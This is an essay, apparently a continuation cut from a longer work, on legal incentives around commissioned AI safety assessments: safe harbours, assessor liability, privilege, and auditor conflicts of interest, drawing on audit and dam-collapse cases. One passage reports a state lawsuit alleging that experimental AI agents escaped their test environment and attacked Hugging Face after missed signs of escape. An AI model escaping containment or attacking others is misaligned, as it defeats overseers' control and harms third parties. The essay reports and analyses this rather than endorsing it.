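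Colorado's SB 24-205, passed in 2024, dealt with discrimination by AI systems in decisions such as hiring and lending. The original text gave companies a presumption of reasonable care if they met its requirements, which included impact assessments for businesses using these systems. The attorney general could rebut the presumption with other evidence. Companies also had a defence if they found and fixed a violation through user feedback, red-teaming or internal review and followed a recognised risk-management framework. Legislators postponed the law in 2025 before it took effect, so the original text is useful mainly as an example of how such a law could be designed.

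The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (TRAIGA) took effect on January 1, 2026. It bans certain intentional uses of AI, such as building a system to encourage self-harm. A company has a defence if it discovers its violation through testing, including red-teaming, or through an internal review while substantially following a recognised framework. A superficial test that finds no violation does not give the company the testing defence. The Texas and Colorado defences apply when the attorney general enforces those laws, and neither is a general defence against an injured person's negligence claim.

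| Rule | What earns protection | Who gains it, and against whom | Does the assessment's quality matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence law | Evidence of reasonable care | The company, against injured people | Yes, because the other side can attack it |
| Delaware section 141(e) | Good-faith reliance on an apparent expert | Directors, against shareholders | In principle, though courts have often asked little |
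| Illinois SB 3444 (stalled bill) | Publishing and following a protocol, without intent or recklessness | The developer, against people harmed in a catastrophe | Barely; the developer need not hire an assessor |
| California SB 813 (early 2025 version) | A certificate from a designated verifier | The developer, against injured people | Indirectly, through control of the verifiers |
| Colorado SB 24-205 (2024 text) | Required procedures, or finding and fixing a violation | The company, against the attorney general | Partly; existence helps, and so does a real finding |
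| Texas TRAIGA | Discovering a violation | The company, against the attorney general | Yes for the testing defence, which requires a finding |

Lawmakers who want to reward good assessments need a way to recognise them. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* warns that it is still "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to. Lawmakers may settle for a certificate or a published document because officials can easily check that it exists.

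### Paying firms to look

The best argument for safe harbours is that looking for faults can expose a developer to liability. If it commissions a thorough review, the report may later prove that it knew about a fault, while a competitor that never looked can plead ignorance. Most of the benefit of finding the fault goes to the public. A legal reward could offset the developer's risk and give it a reason to look.

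Whether this works depends on what the developer must do after the test. In the worked example, the safeguard costs 20 and is worth about 60 to a developer after an alarm, because the developer stands to lose 200 if the model is dangerous. If the law removes that loss for every developer that commissions the test, regardless of how the developer responds to the result, the safeguard is worth just under 20, a one-in-five chance of saving a gain of 100. The developer then has a reason to commission the test but no financial reason to add the safeguard after an alarm, so it leaves the safeguard out.

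Now suppose the law protects only developers that add the safeguard after an alarm. Such a developer expects to make about 97 per model before subtracting the price of the test, compared with 91 if it skips the test and faces full liability. It has good reason to commission the test and act on the result. This version also has a drawback, because 6 dangerous models in every 1,000 would still pass the test and their victims would receive nothing from the developer.

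Fairness opinions illustrate the risk of the looser kind of reward. Delaware's courts gave boards a reason to buy these opinions, and banks supplied ones whose valuations moved with the risk of a lawsuit. Liu's results suggest that some buyers learned something anyway. The evidence is less encouraging for special purpose acquisition companies (SPACs), shell companies that raise money from the public to merge with a private business. *Fairness Opinions and SPAC Reform* (2023) found that their boards obtained opinions that did not address whether the merger was fair to the public shareholders, who most needed to know.

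Compulsory insurance might give firms a reason to assess their risks without excusing them from paying for the harm they cause. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI suggested it to Politico as a way to make insurers work out the risks. An insurer that expects to pay for a disaster wants an accurate assessment, even if its client would prefer a comforting one. PPC Land draws a comparison with American nuclear plants, whose operators are liable regardless of intent and fund shared insurance pools. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the pools paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. Weil cautioned that regulators understand how to prevent nuclear accidents much better than AI ones, and that if the government covered extreme AI losses without similar regulation, it would be giving up on preventing them.

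### Who can sue the assessor

If a report helps to clear the developer, an injured person might sue whoever wrote it. The leading American case on such claims concerns accountants. In 1924 Touche, Niven & Company certified a balance sheet showing that Fred Stern & Company, a rubber importer, was worth more than $1 million. Stern was in fact insolvent. A lender, Ultramares, relied on the certificate and lost its money.

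In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court ruled that a lender could not sue its borrower's accountants for ordinary negligence, because it had neither a contract with them nor a relationship close to one. It could still sue for fraud. Judge Benjamin Cardozo feared that otherwise a single careless mistake would expose accountants to liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class".

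Many states have since allowed claims by a limited group of people the adviser knew would rely on the work. These rules mostly concern lost money, and courts have sometimes extended liability further when somebody was hurt. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a California appeals court let a shopper who had slipped in new shoes sue the publisher of Good Housekeeping magazine, which had given the shoes its seal of approval. An AI evaluator that publicly vouches for a model might face a similar claim, but a stranger would find it much harder to sue one that sends a confidential memo to the developer's safety staff.

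Assessors can narrow their exposure further by contract. Davidoff describes how banks address fairness opinions to the board to make it harder for shareholders to claim they relied on them. The opinions also state that they are not advice on how to vote. The client usually promises to cover the bank's legal losses and releases it from claims except those for gross negligence or wilful misconduct. A release or a cap on damages binds the client that signed it, but does not automatically bind an injured third party. Even so, a third party who wins in court may find that the assessor has little money to pay damages.

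Suppose, again with invented figures, that a model causes $1 billion of harm after a careless evaluator missed an obvious fault. The court finds that the developer reasonably trusted the evaluator, which has $5 million in assets and insurance. Even if the victims win all of that, they bear the other $995 million. If the court decides that the evaluator owed them no duty, they bear the full $1 billion. The blame has moved to a party that cannot pay, and neither company has lost much by getting the risk wrong.

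Making evaluators liable for the full amount might not help. A small nonprofit could not buy that much insurance and might stop doing the work, and the evaluators that stayed might copy the banks and write letters that commit them to nothing. The developer has more money and controls the model, so a legislature could let it hire outside assessors but keep it responsible for harm that the assessors carelessly fail to foresee. Under the usual banking terms, the client already bears some of the adviser's losses because it promises to cover them. Anyone judging an AI assessment should therefore ask to see the contract as well as the report, and check who pays if the assessor is wrong.

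## When an assessment becomes evidence against the party that commissioned it

A developer that commissions an assessment as a shield takes a risk, because the assessor may find something dangerous. If the developer releases the model anyway and it injures someone, the victim's lawyers can show a jury that the company had a written warning. This is the main objection to the theory that assessments are liability shields. A company that cared only about its legal exposure might do better without a report.

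Ford's own crash tests were used against it in a lawsuit over the Pinto, a small car whose fuel tank could rupture in a rear-end collision. Ford's engineers had crashed prototypes before the car went on sale and seen them leak fuel. Changes costing a few dollars a car would have made it safer. When a badly burned teenager sued, a California jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the trial judge cut to $3.5 million. An appeals court upheld the reduced award in *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company* (1981), relying partly on evidence that managers knew about the crash tests.

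### What a warning proves

A developer that never looks for dangers can still lose a negligence case, but a report identifying the danger makes the victim's case easier. The victim no longer has to argue about what a careful company would have discovered, because the developer had already discovered the danger. A judge may admit the report to show that the developer was warned, even if hearsay rules prevent lawyers from using it to prove that the warning was correct.

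Recklessness, such as seeing a red light and speeding through a busy crossing, is more serious than carelessness, such as failing to notice the light. An alarming report does not by itself prove recklessness, since the developer may have fixed the fault or had good reasons to think the assessor was wrong. A dated, written response to the findings would help the developer show this.

Punitive damages are money a defendant pays on top of compensation, as a punishment and a deterrent. In California, the victim must present clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, and malice includes consciously disregarding other people's safety. If the defendant is a company, the victim must also connect the misconduct to an officer, director or managing agent. A report that stays with a junior safety team is therefore less damaging to the company in court than one that reaches the board.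 But a report is more useful when it reaches the board, because the board can delay a release and the junior team usually can't.

The worked example shows how this could affect a developer's choices. Suppose the developer normally bears 200 of the loss from a dangerous model, but a jury would add punitive damages of four times that amount if it had ignored an alarm, bringing its loss to 1,000. Leaving out the price of the test, the developer's average results would be as follows.

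| What the developer does | Average gain per model |
|---|---|
| Skips the test and releases every model | 91 |
| Tests, and releases flagged models unchanged | 72 |
| Tests, and holds back flagged models | 86 |
| Tests, and adds the safeguard (cost 20) to flagged models | 96 |

Once a test has raised an alarm, the developer does better by acting on it. If a safeguard exists, the developer also has a good reason to commission the test. But if the only remedy is to hold the model back, the developer earns 91 by never testing and 86 by testing. In that case, punitive damages would make the developer act on a warning from a test that it has a financial reason not to commission.

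If developers face a high enough loss for every dangerous release, whether or not they tested, then testing models and holding back the flagged ones becomes more profitable than releasing them all untested. Making companies pay for dangers they missed can therefore discourage ignorance, whereas punishing them only for dangers they knew about can encourage it.

### The suits against AI developers

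On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts, mainly under consumer protection laws, which forbid companies to mislead customers. Their main charge, as Bernard and Hendrix explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), is that the company made unfounded claims about the safety of its products. The states cite whistleblowers and internal watchdogs as evidence that OpenAI should have known about the dangers. Iowa adds a separate count over the testing of autonomous agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own.

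According to the Associated Press' *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), the states say the harms were foreseeable and that OpenAI misled people into thinking ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that they want court orders, civil penalties and damages, and that some want to restrict self-improving models unless their developer can show they are aligned with human values. OpenAI answered that it had introduced parental controls and other age-appropriate protections, and would keep strengthening its safeguards.

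An assessment could help either side in such a case. Good results would support OpenAI's claim that it tested carefully, while a bad result it kept quiet would suggest it knew its public statements were wrong. In *Safety claims are becoming legal claims (Anthropic and AP)*, the consultant Neely (2026) argues that either an independent evaluator or a court will eventually test a company's safety claims, and that the evaluator is cheaper. That is reasonable advice for a company that intends to fix what the evaluator finds, but one that doesn't may end up paying for both the evaluation and a court case.

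Florida's complaint against OpenAI and Altman, filed in June, comes closer to treating expert advice as proof of guilt. The Florida Attorney General alleges that they disregarded repeated warnings from experts inside and outside the company. The ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* reports that the ten counts include negligence, gross negligence and, against OpenAI, fraudulent misrepresentation. Knowledge is especially important to the fraud count, because fraud generally requires a false statement by someone who knew it was false or did not care whether it was true.

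California's attorney general followed on November 16 with claims of unfair competition and public nuisance over a July 2026 incident in which hundreds of OpenAI's experimental agents escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous, broke its own policies and ignored or missed signs of escape in the preceding weeks. It also notes that OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. If the state wins, the judge can consider how wilful the misconduct was when setting the penalty, so evidence of earlier warnings could increase it.

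Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, and three other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and two SpaceX companies on November 12, asking a San Francisco court to halt development of the most advanced models. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites a 2015 remark by Altman that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world", an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of a 25% chance that things go very badly, and a warning in Anthropic's share prospectus about the scale of a possible catastrophe. The groups argue that such statements show the companies know they have no reliable way to control their systems.

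California's Unfair Competition Law does not require the nonprofits to prove that the companies knew of any danger, and it does not provide for punitive damages. The executives' warnings may still persuade a judge that the danger justifies an order. The nonprofits face other obstacles, including a rule that private plaintiffs must have lost money or property because of the conduct they challenge. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) appeared the day after the filing, before any defendant had responded or any court had ruled. The states have not yet proved their allegations either.

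These cases show that plaintiffs look hard for evidence of what a developer knew, and they have found much of it in speeches, leaks and the companies' own admissions. It remains uncertain how judges will treat a commissioned assessment, but an evaluator's report would be more specific than an executive's remark that AI could end the world. It might describe the fault that later caused the harm and give the date the company learned of it.

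### Disclosure in Europe

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive gives injured people a way to get such reports. Member states must apply it to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. The directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and lets people claim compensation for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm) and some damage to property and data. Liability is strict, so the victim must prove a defect, the damage and a causal link between them, but not carelessness.

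A victim who presents enough evidence to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and protect trade secrets. If the manufacturer does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective, though the manufacturer can rebut this presumption. Courts also presume a defect if the product did not meet mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of harm the victim suffered, or if it obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use.

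Suppose an evaluator privately tells a developer that its chatbot encourages vulnerable users to harm themselves, and the developer releases it unchanged. A victim could ask for the evaluator's report. Producing it gives the victim evidence of the defect, but if the developer refuses, the court presumes the defect exists. The report would also undermine the defence that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the problem, because the evaluator had already found it.

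A developer that never tested has no such report to hand over, and the directive contains no separate presumption against companies that don't test. However, not testing protects a developer less than it would in an American case that depends on recklessness. The developer is liable for a defect even if it didn't know the defect existed, and the defence based on scientific knowledge depends on what anyone could have discovered. A court can also presume a defect if the technology is so complex that proving one would be excessively difficult, provided the victim shows that a defect is likely.

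### How lawyers change what gets written

American companies can sometimes keep a report out of court by claiming legal privilege. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to get legal advice. The work-product doctrine protects documents prepared in expectation of a lawsuit. Neither protects the underlying facts, so if a model gave instructions for making a toxin, a company cannot keep that secret by describing it to a lawyer.

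The American bank Capital One tested the limits of this protection after an intruder took data on about 106 million people in 2019. It already had a contract with the security firm Mandiant for help with such incidents. After the breach, the bank's outside lawyers signed an agreement under which Mandiant would do essentially the same work at their direction. The bank later gave Mandiant's report to about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountant.

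In May 2020, a federal magistrate judge in Virginia ordered Capital One to give Mandiant's report to customers who were suing the bank. Capital One had to show that Mandiant would not have written a similar report if nobody had expected a lawsuit, and the judge found that it had not. The bank had first paid Mandiant from a retainer it classed as a business expense, and the lawyers' involvement had changed little about the work. A district judge upheld the order in June.

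The same reasoning would expose many AI assessments. A developer that commissions a review to decide whether to release a model has an ordinary business reason for it, so the work-product doctrine probably won't apply. The developer could improve its chances of protection by having lawyers hire the assessor, keeping the report away from engineers and saying that the report's purpose was legal advice. Each step would make the report less useful for the release decision.

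Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods studied this problem in cybersecurity for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), interviewing more than 60 people, including lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers and regulators. They found that lawyers often restrict investigators' direct contact with the client, limit who sees their conclusions and tell them not to recommend improvements. Some lawyers ask investigators not to write a report. As a result, the client may pay experts to investigate a breach and never receive a clear list of what to fix.

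Interviews are a good way to discover such habits, which companies have little reason to publicise, but they cannot show how many later breaches the habits caused. Cybersecurity investigators also tend to arrive after an incident, when a lawsuit is already likely, whereas many AI evaluators work before a release. Lawyers may have interfered less with AI evaluators so far, though the recent suits give developers a reason to involve lawyers more.

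Whistleblowers have made similar allegations about Meta's research on children. In September 2025, *The Washington Post* reported that four current and former employees had given documents to Congress. They alleged that Meta changed its rules for sensitive research after Frances Haugen, a former employee, leaked internal studies in 2021. They said the company advised researchers to involve lawyers so that privilege would cover their communications, or to describe findings more vaguely and avoid words such as "illegal". Jason Sattizahn, a former researcher, also said a manager had ordered the deletion of a recording in which a teenager described sexual approaches to a younger brother in virtual reality.

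Meta called this a false narrative stitched together from a few examples. It said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including young people's safety, in its virtual-reality division since the start of 2022. It also said privacy law required it to delete data collected from children under 13 without a parent's consent. The number of studies is relevant to whether Meta stopped asking questions, but much less to whether lawyers narrowed the questions or softened the answers.

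Legal exposure can also push companies to act. The Associated Press reports that in August 2026 Meta agreed to stronger child-safety measures in an $18 billion settlement that ended a trial over teenagers' use of social media. A developer facing legal risk may fix a fault, but it may also ask an assessor to examine a narrower set of dangers, or not hire one. Someone judging an assessment should therefore check whether lawyers hired the assessor or edited the questions, and whether the assessor could put recommendations in writing.

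### Protecting candid audits

One proposed remedy is to protect companies that examine themselves honestly. American environmental law offers two models. Oregon passed a law in 1993 that let companies keep environmental audits confidential in many legal proceedings, and other states followed with similar privileges or immunity from penalties. The federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) opposed these privileges. Its own Audit Policy, issued in 1995 and revised in 2000, reduces penalties for companies that find, report and correct their violations.

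The revised policy requires a company to act on what it finds, unlike a safe harbour that only requires it to have a report. The company normally has 21 days to report a violation after discovering it and 60 days to correct it. If it meets all the conditions, it avoids the part of the penalty based on the seriousness of the violation, though the EPA can still recover any money the company saved by breaking the law. Repeat violations and violations that caused serious actual harm do not qualify.

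Confidentiality probably doesn't lead to many more audits. In a 1998 survey for the National Conference of State Legislatures, state privilege and immunity laws made no significant difference to how much companies audited. Many companies had other reasons to audit. In a 1995 survey by the accounting firm Price Waterhouse, over 90% of companies that audited said one reason was to find and correct violations before government inspectors found them.

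The evidence for reducing penalties is better. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found in *Coerced Confessions* (2008) that facilities were more likely to report their own violations if they had recently faced enforcement or if state law gave them immunity for what they disclosed. Their second study, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), found that companies that reported violations and committed to policing themselves later improved their compliance and environmental performance. Companies chose whether to take part, so some of the improvement may have occurred because those that volunteered were already more likely to improve.

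In *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004), Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico compared violations that companies had reported under the Audit Policy with those the EPA had found itself, and found that the self-reported ones were typically minor. A similar policy for AI might likewise produce many reports of missing paperwork and few of models that could help someone build a weapon. It would also lack some of the pressure that made the environmental policy work. Factories face inspectors and detailed pollution limits, while AI developers have fewer binding standards to violate and fewer officials who might discover a problem first.

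A complete privilege for AI assessments would go further than this evidence supports. It would keep findings from people injured by the model, even if the developer had read the report and done nothing. Lawmakers could instead reduce regulatory penalties for developers that promptly report and fix a danger, while leaving victims free to sue and obtain the assessment. American evidence law makes a similar distinction. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, victims generally cannot use a repair made after an accident to prove that the company was at fault, but many courts let them use the investigation that led to it.

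Reduced penalties would not help much when the only safe response is to withhold a profitable model. In the worked example, the developer loses about 5 per model by testing and holding back the flagged ones, and it can avoid that loss by not testing. A legal duty to test would remove this option, as long as someone other than the developer decides what the test must cover.

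## What auditing shows about who chooses and pays the assessor

A legal duty to test does little good if the developer can hire a tester who is unlikely to find anything. Other industries have had this problem for decades, because financial auditors, credit rating agencies and factory inspectors usually work for the company they examine, or for one that wants a good result. Pollution audits in India provide the best evidence on whether this arrangement distorts reports and whether changing it helps.

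### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, a state in western India, required yearly environmental audits of plants likely to pollute heavily. Each plant hired and paid a private firm, which had to visit three times a year, measure the pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and report to the plant and the state's Pollution Control Board. The court foresaw the conflict of interest, so audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and the Board could ban firms that filed false reports.

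These safeguards failed. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000. Many auditors therefore cannot have taken all the readings they reported. The Board thought the audits were useless and barely reviewed them.

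With the Board's help, the researchers put 233 randomly chosen plants under new rules for 2009 and 2010, while another 240 kept the old ones. The new rules changed several things:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
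- In the second year, auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit if their readings were among the more accurate half, and 35,000 or 40,000 if they were not.

Towards the end of the second year, the engineers also made surprise checks at plants under the old rules. Auditors there had reported 93% of plants as within the legal limit for dust in chimney gases, and 73% as just inside it, at 75% to 100% of the limit. The engineers found only 19% in that range and 59% over the limit. If plants had really been cleaning up just enough to comply, the engineers would also have found most of them just inside the limit.

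The pattern held across pollutants. The figures below follow from the paper's estimates.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the limit, according to repeat checks | 56% | 62% |
| Violations auditors reported, as a share of those the checks found | About 35% | About 86% |

In the worked example from earlier sections, a test of an AI model was worth about 38 to society. If the assessor reported only 35% of its alarms, the value would fall to about 13.

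Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules in the same year, and they reported more violations at plants that had not hired them. The new rules therefore changed how firms behaved, rather than simply attracting more honest ones.

Plants under the new rules also polluted less. Their average pollution about six months after the last audit was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others, mainly because their waste water was cleaner. A few very dirty plants under the old rules account for part of that gap, and capping extreme readings shrinks it to about 0.11. Nearly all the improvement came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit barely rose. This is probably because better information changed what plants did only where they expected the Board to act on it. The Board threatened to close a plant or cut off its power in under 10% of cases when a reading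 was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in over 70% when it was more than ten times the limit.

Random assignment, central payment, the higher fee and the repeat checks all began at the same time, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began in the second year, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. They argue that the parts depend on one another. Without checks, an auditor could keep the higher fee, or share it with the plant, and still invent the readings. Auditors known for leniency would still win business if checks were the only reform. Paying AI evaluators from a neutral fund while developers still choose them would therefore be a reform that the Gujarat experiment did not test.

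### Bias without dishonesty

An auditor who records a reading that nobody took knows it is false. Most financial auditors face harder questions, such as how much of a debt a customer will eventually repay, and may sincerely believe a wrong answer. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) argue that professionals often do not notice how far a conflict of interest has compromised them, a process they call "moral seduction".

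In an experiment described in *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (Max Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, 2002), students read identical information about a fictional company that was for sale. Some played the buyer or the seller, and others played an auditor working for one side. The seller's auditors publicly valued the company higher than the buyer's auditors did. The researchers then asked the auditors for their private valuations and offered to pay them for coming close to the estimate of impartial experts. The seller's auditors still gave valuations about 30% higher on average than the buyer's auditors. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (2010), Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman also found that public and private judgements matched, and concluded that participants believed their own biased assessments.

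In the other experiment, 139 professional auditors judged five ambiguous accounting cases. Those who imagined that the company had hired them were about 30% more likely to accept its accounts than those who imagined working for a different company that did business with it. Nobody's income depended on the answer. Real auditors can lose a client, which should make the bias worse, but they also face supervisors and possible lawsuits, which may limit it.

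Philip Tetlock's experiments on accountability in the early 1980s suggest how such a bias might develop. Tetlock told students they would have to justify their political opinions to a stranger. Students who knew the stranger's politics shifted their opinions towards the stranger's, while students who did not know considered more sides of the question. An evaluator who reports to a developer a week before a launch is in a similar position to the first group, because the evaluator knows what the developer hopes to hear.

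A common remedy is to disclose the conflict of interest and let readers make allowances. Daylian Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Participants saw a jar of coins briefly from a distance and guessed its value with help from an adviser who had inspected it closely. Advisers who were paid more for accurate guesses suggested about $16 on average. Advisers who were paid more for high guesses suggested about $20 when their incentive was not disclosed and about $24 when it was. Guessers who knew about the incentive discounted the advice, but by too little, and their guesses were slightly higher than those of guessers who didn't know.

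Advisers may feel freer to exaggerate once they have given fair warning, or may exaggerate to offset the discount they expect. Cain's later doctoral thesis examines the shortcomings of disclosure, including which organisations might reduce or worsen them. According to Martin's summary on an accounting reference site, the 2002 article argues that investors cannot accurately adjust for a conflict an auditor has disclosed. The coin experiment involved strangers, and an investor or official who reads many reports by the same evaluator might learn how much to discount them. But when a system card discloses that the developer paid for the evaluation, most readers have no way to correct for that.

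### Credit ratings and company accounts

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay. Investors used to buy ratings, but around 1970 Moody's began charging the borrowers who issue the bonds instead, and Standard & Poor's did the same in 1974. In *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012), John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie found that Moody's gave higher ratings than Standard & Poor's while only Moody's was charging issuers. After Standard & Poor's began charging them too, its ratings rose and the gap closed. The increase was among bonds that promised larger fees or carried more risk, where the conflict of interest was greatest.

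Duflo and colleagues cite two other studies that point the same way. One compared ratings of the same companies by an agency paid by issuers and an agency paid by investors. The two disagreed more when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake. The other study examined one agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations, which are bundles of loans. The agency's surveillance team judged them more accurately than the more commercially minded team that rated them, and the difference between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. Since the agency had staff who could see the problem, a lack of expertise does not explain its ratings.

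Issuers could also ask several agencies for a preliminary opinion and pay only for the one they liked. In 2008 New York's attorney general made the main agencies agree to charge up front. This removed the agency's reason to please the issuer at that stage, but the issuer could still choose among agencies. An AI developer that consults three evaluators and quotes one has the same freedom, so readers should ask who else the developer approached.

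The accounting scandals of 2001 and 2002 led to a broader reform. The energy company Enron had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing in 2000 and $27 million for other work. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 left American companies paying their auditors, but it gave the hiring to independent directors, reduced the other services auditors can sell to the companies they audit, and created a board to inspect auditors' work. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, wanted companies to change audit firms regularly, but Congress required only that the partner in charge of an audit step aside after five years.

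Inspection seems to help even when the client still pays the auditor. Some countries did not let the American board inspect auditors there, including those whose clients sold shares in the United States. Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) compared these auditors with ones the board could inspect, and found that auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report weaknesses in its financial controls.

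The case for requiring a change of auditor is weaker. Gujarat's three-year limit did not prevent false reports, since a plant could replace one lenient auditor with another. Italy has required listed companies to change audit firms since the 1970s. Mara Cameran and colleagues found in *Are There Adverse Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?* (2015) that new auditors there worked extra hours at first, and that reported earnings were less reliable in the early years after a change.

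### Factory inspections

Clothing and electronics brands send inspectors to their suppliers to look for child labour, blocked fire exits and unpaid overtime. Either the brand or the factory pays. Harvard Business School's *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, a summary for managers, applies the Gujarat results to these inspections. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016), by Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill, provides more direct evidence from nearly 17,000 inspections. Inspectors reported fewer violations when the factory paid. They also reported fewer when a member of the team had visited the factory before, when the team had less training or experience, and when all its members were men.

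Nobody repeated these inspections, so the number of violations each team missed is unknown. Factories that pay for their own inspections may also differ from the rest in unmeasured ways. Still, the result agrees with the one from Gujarat, where independent engineers did check the auditors' work. The effect of earlier visits is a reason for concern about AI evaluators who work with the same developer's staff year after year.

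Having more assessors may not solve the problem. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Toffel and other colleagues studied 28 million vehicle emissions tests. Garages with more local competitors passed a larger share of cars, and a garage that failed a car was more likely to lose the customer if other garages were nearby.

### The Brumadinho dam

The mining company Vale stored waste from its Córrego do Feijão iron mine, near the Brazilian town of Brumadinho, behind a dam about 86 metres high. Brazilian law required regular declarations that such dams were stable, and mining companies hired the engineers who signed them. In 2018 a Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD, a German testing group, certified the dam for Vale.

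The main danger was liquefaction, in which wet waste suddenly loses its strength and flows like a liquid. Engineers express the margin against this as a safety factor:

safety factor = strength of the material ÷ strength needed to hold the dam up

A dam fails when its factor of safety drops below 1. According to a complaint the SEC later filed against Vale, the calculated factor for liquefaction was 1.09, while a panel of experts Vale had convened recommended at least 1.3. TÜV SÜD's engineers accepted a minimum of 1.05, which allowed them to declare the dam stable despite the thin margin their calculation had shown.

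Brazilian investigators found a May 2018 email in which a TÜV SÜD engineer predicted that the dam would fall short of the required standard and that Vale would press the firm to sign anyway. After the collapse, the engineer told police that a Vale manager had asked whether TÜV SÜD was going to sign, and that the question had sounded like a threat to the contract. Prosecutors also allege that Vale had replaced a consultancy that would not certify the dam. The criminal court has not yet ruled on any of this.

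The dam collapsed at lunchtime on January 25, 2019, and buried the mine's offices and canteen. The families count 272 dead, including two unborn children.

The declaration did not protect Vale from having to pay. In 2021 Vale agreed to pay 37.7 billion reais (about $7 billion) to settle with the state of Minas Gerais and other authorities, and in 2023 it paid $55.9 million to settle the SEC's accusation that it had misled investors with unreliable stability declarations. It is still contesting smaller sums. Portal AZ's *Justiça de MG suspende multa de 87,9 milhões aplicada à Vale* (2026) reports that a state court temporarily suspended a fine of 87.9 million reais in July 2026. Mendes's *Fachin suspende decisão do STJ e libera benefício a vítimas de Brumadinho* (2026) reports that in November the president of Brazil's Supreme Court released new emergency payments to people affected by the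 collapse, while Vale was trying to overturn the order to fund them.

In Brazil, the criminal trial of Vale and TÜV SÜD staff began in February 2026. *Brumadinho* (Costa, 2026) reports that a higher court reopened the case against Vale's former chief executive, Fábio Schvartsman, in early June. *Tragédia de Brumadinho* (Carneiro, 2026) reports that on June 16 the same court refused a request from three TÜV SÜD engineers and one Vale engineer to throw out the prosecution.

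TÜV SÜD also faces a lawsuit in Munich, where about 1,500 survivors and relatives want roughly €600 million. They argue that if the firm had withheld the declaration, communities would have been evacuated and miners would not have gone to work below the dam. TÜV SÜD replies that its declarations complied with Brazilian law at the time, according to Antenne Bayern's *Münchner Prozess um Dammbruch mit 270 Toten geht weiter*. The court resumed hearings on December 2, 2026, and set two more for December 3 and 10. Nascimento (2026) reports in *Engenheiros que atestaram estabilidade de barragem da Vale em Brumadinho serão ouvidos* that the court has called the engineers who vouched for the dam.

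The Munich judges must decide whether the German parent company shares responsibility for what its subsidiary did. They want to know what data a German engineer had seen and whether those data were enough to judge the dam. A week before the hearings, the technical reports they had ordered still had not arrived, according to *Schadenersatzprozess gegen TÜV-Süd wegen Staudammbruch geht weiter*. Munich prosecutors have been investigating a German TÜV SÜD manager for negligent homicide since 2019 without deciding whether to bring charges. ECCHR's *Brumadinho-Dammbruch*, a statement by a human rights group that supported the criminal complaint, warns that the time to bring charges will run out in January 2029.

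Dozens of Brazilian mining dams, including several of Vale's, did not obtain new declarations when these fell due in March 2019, two months after the collapse. Mining companies still chose and paid the engineers. The most likely explanation is that engineers had seen colleagues arrested and now feared signing more than losing a client, though some may have become too cautious and refused to certify safe dams.

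### When client-paid audits work

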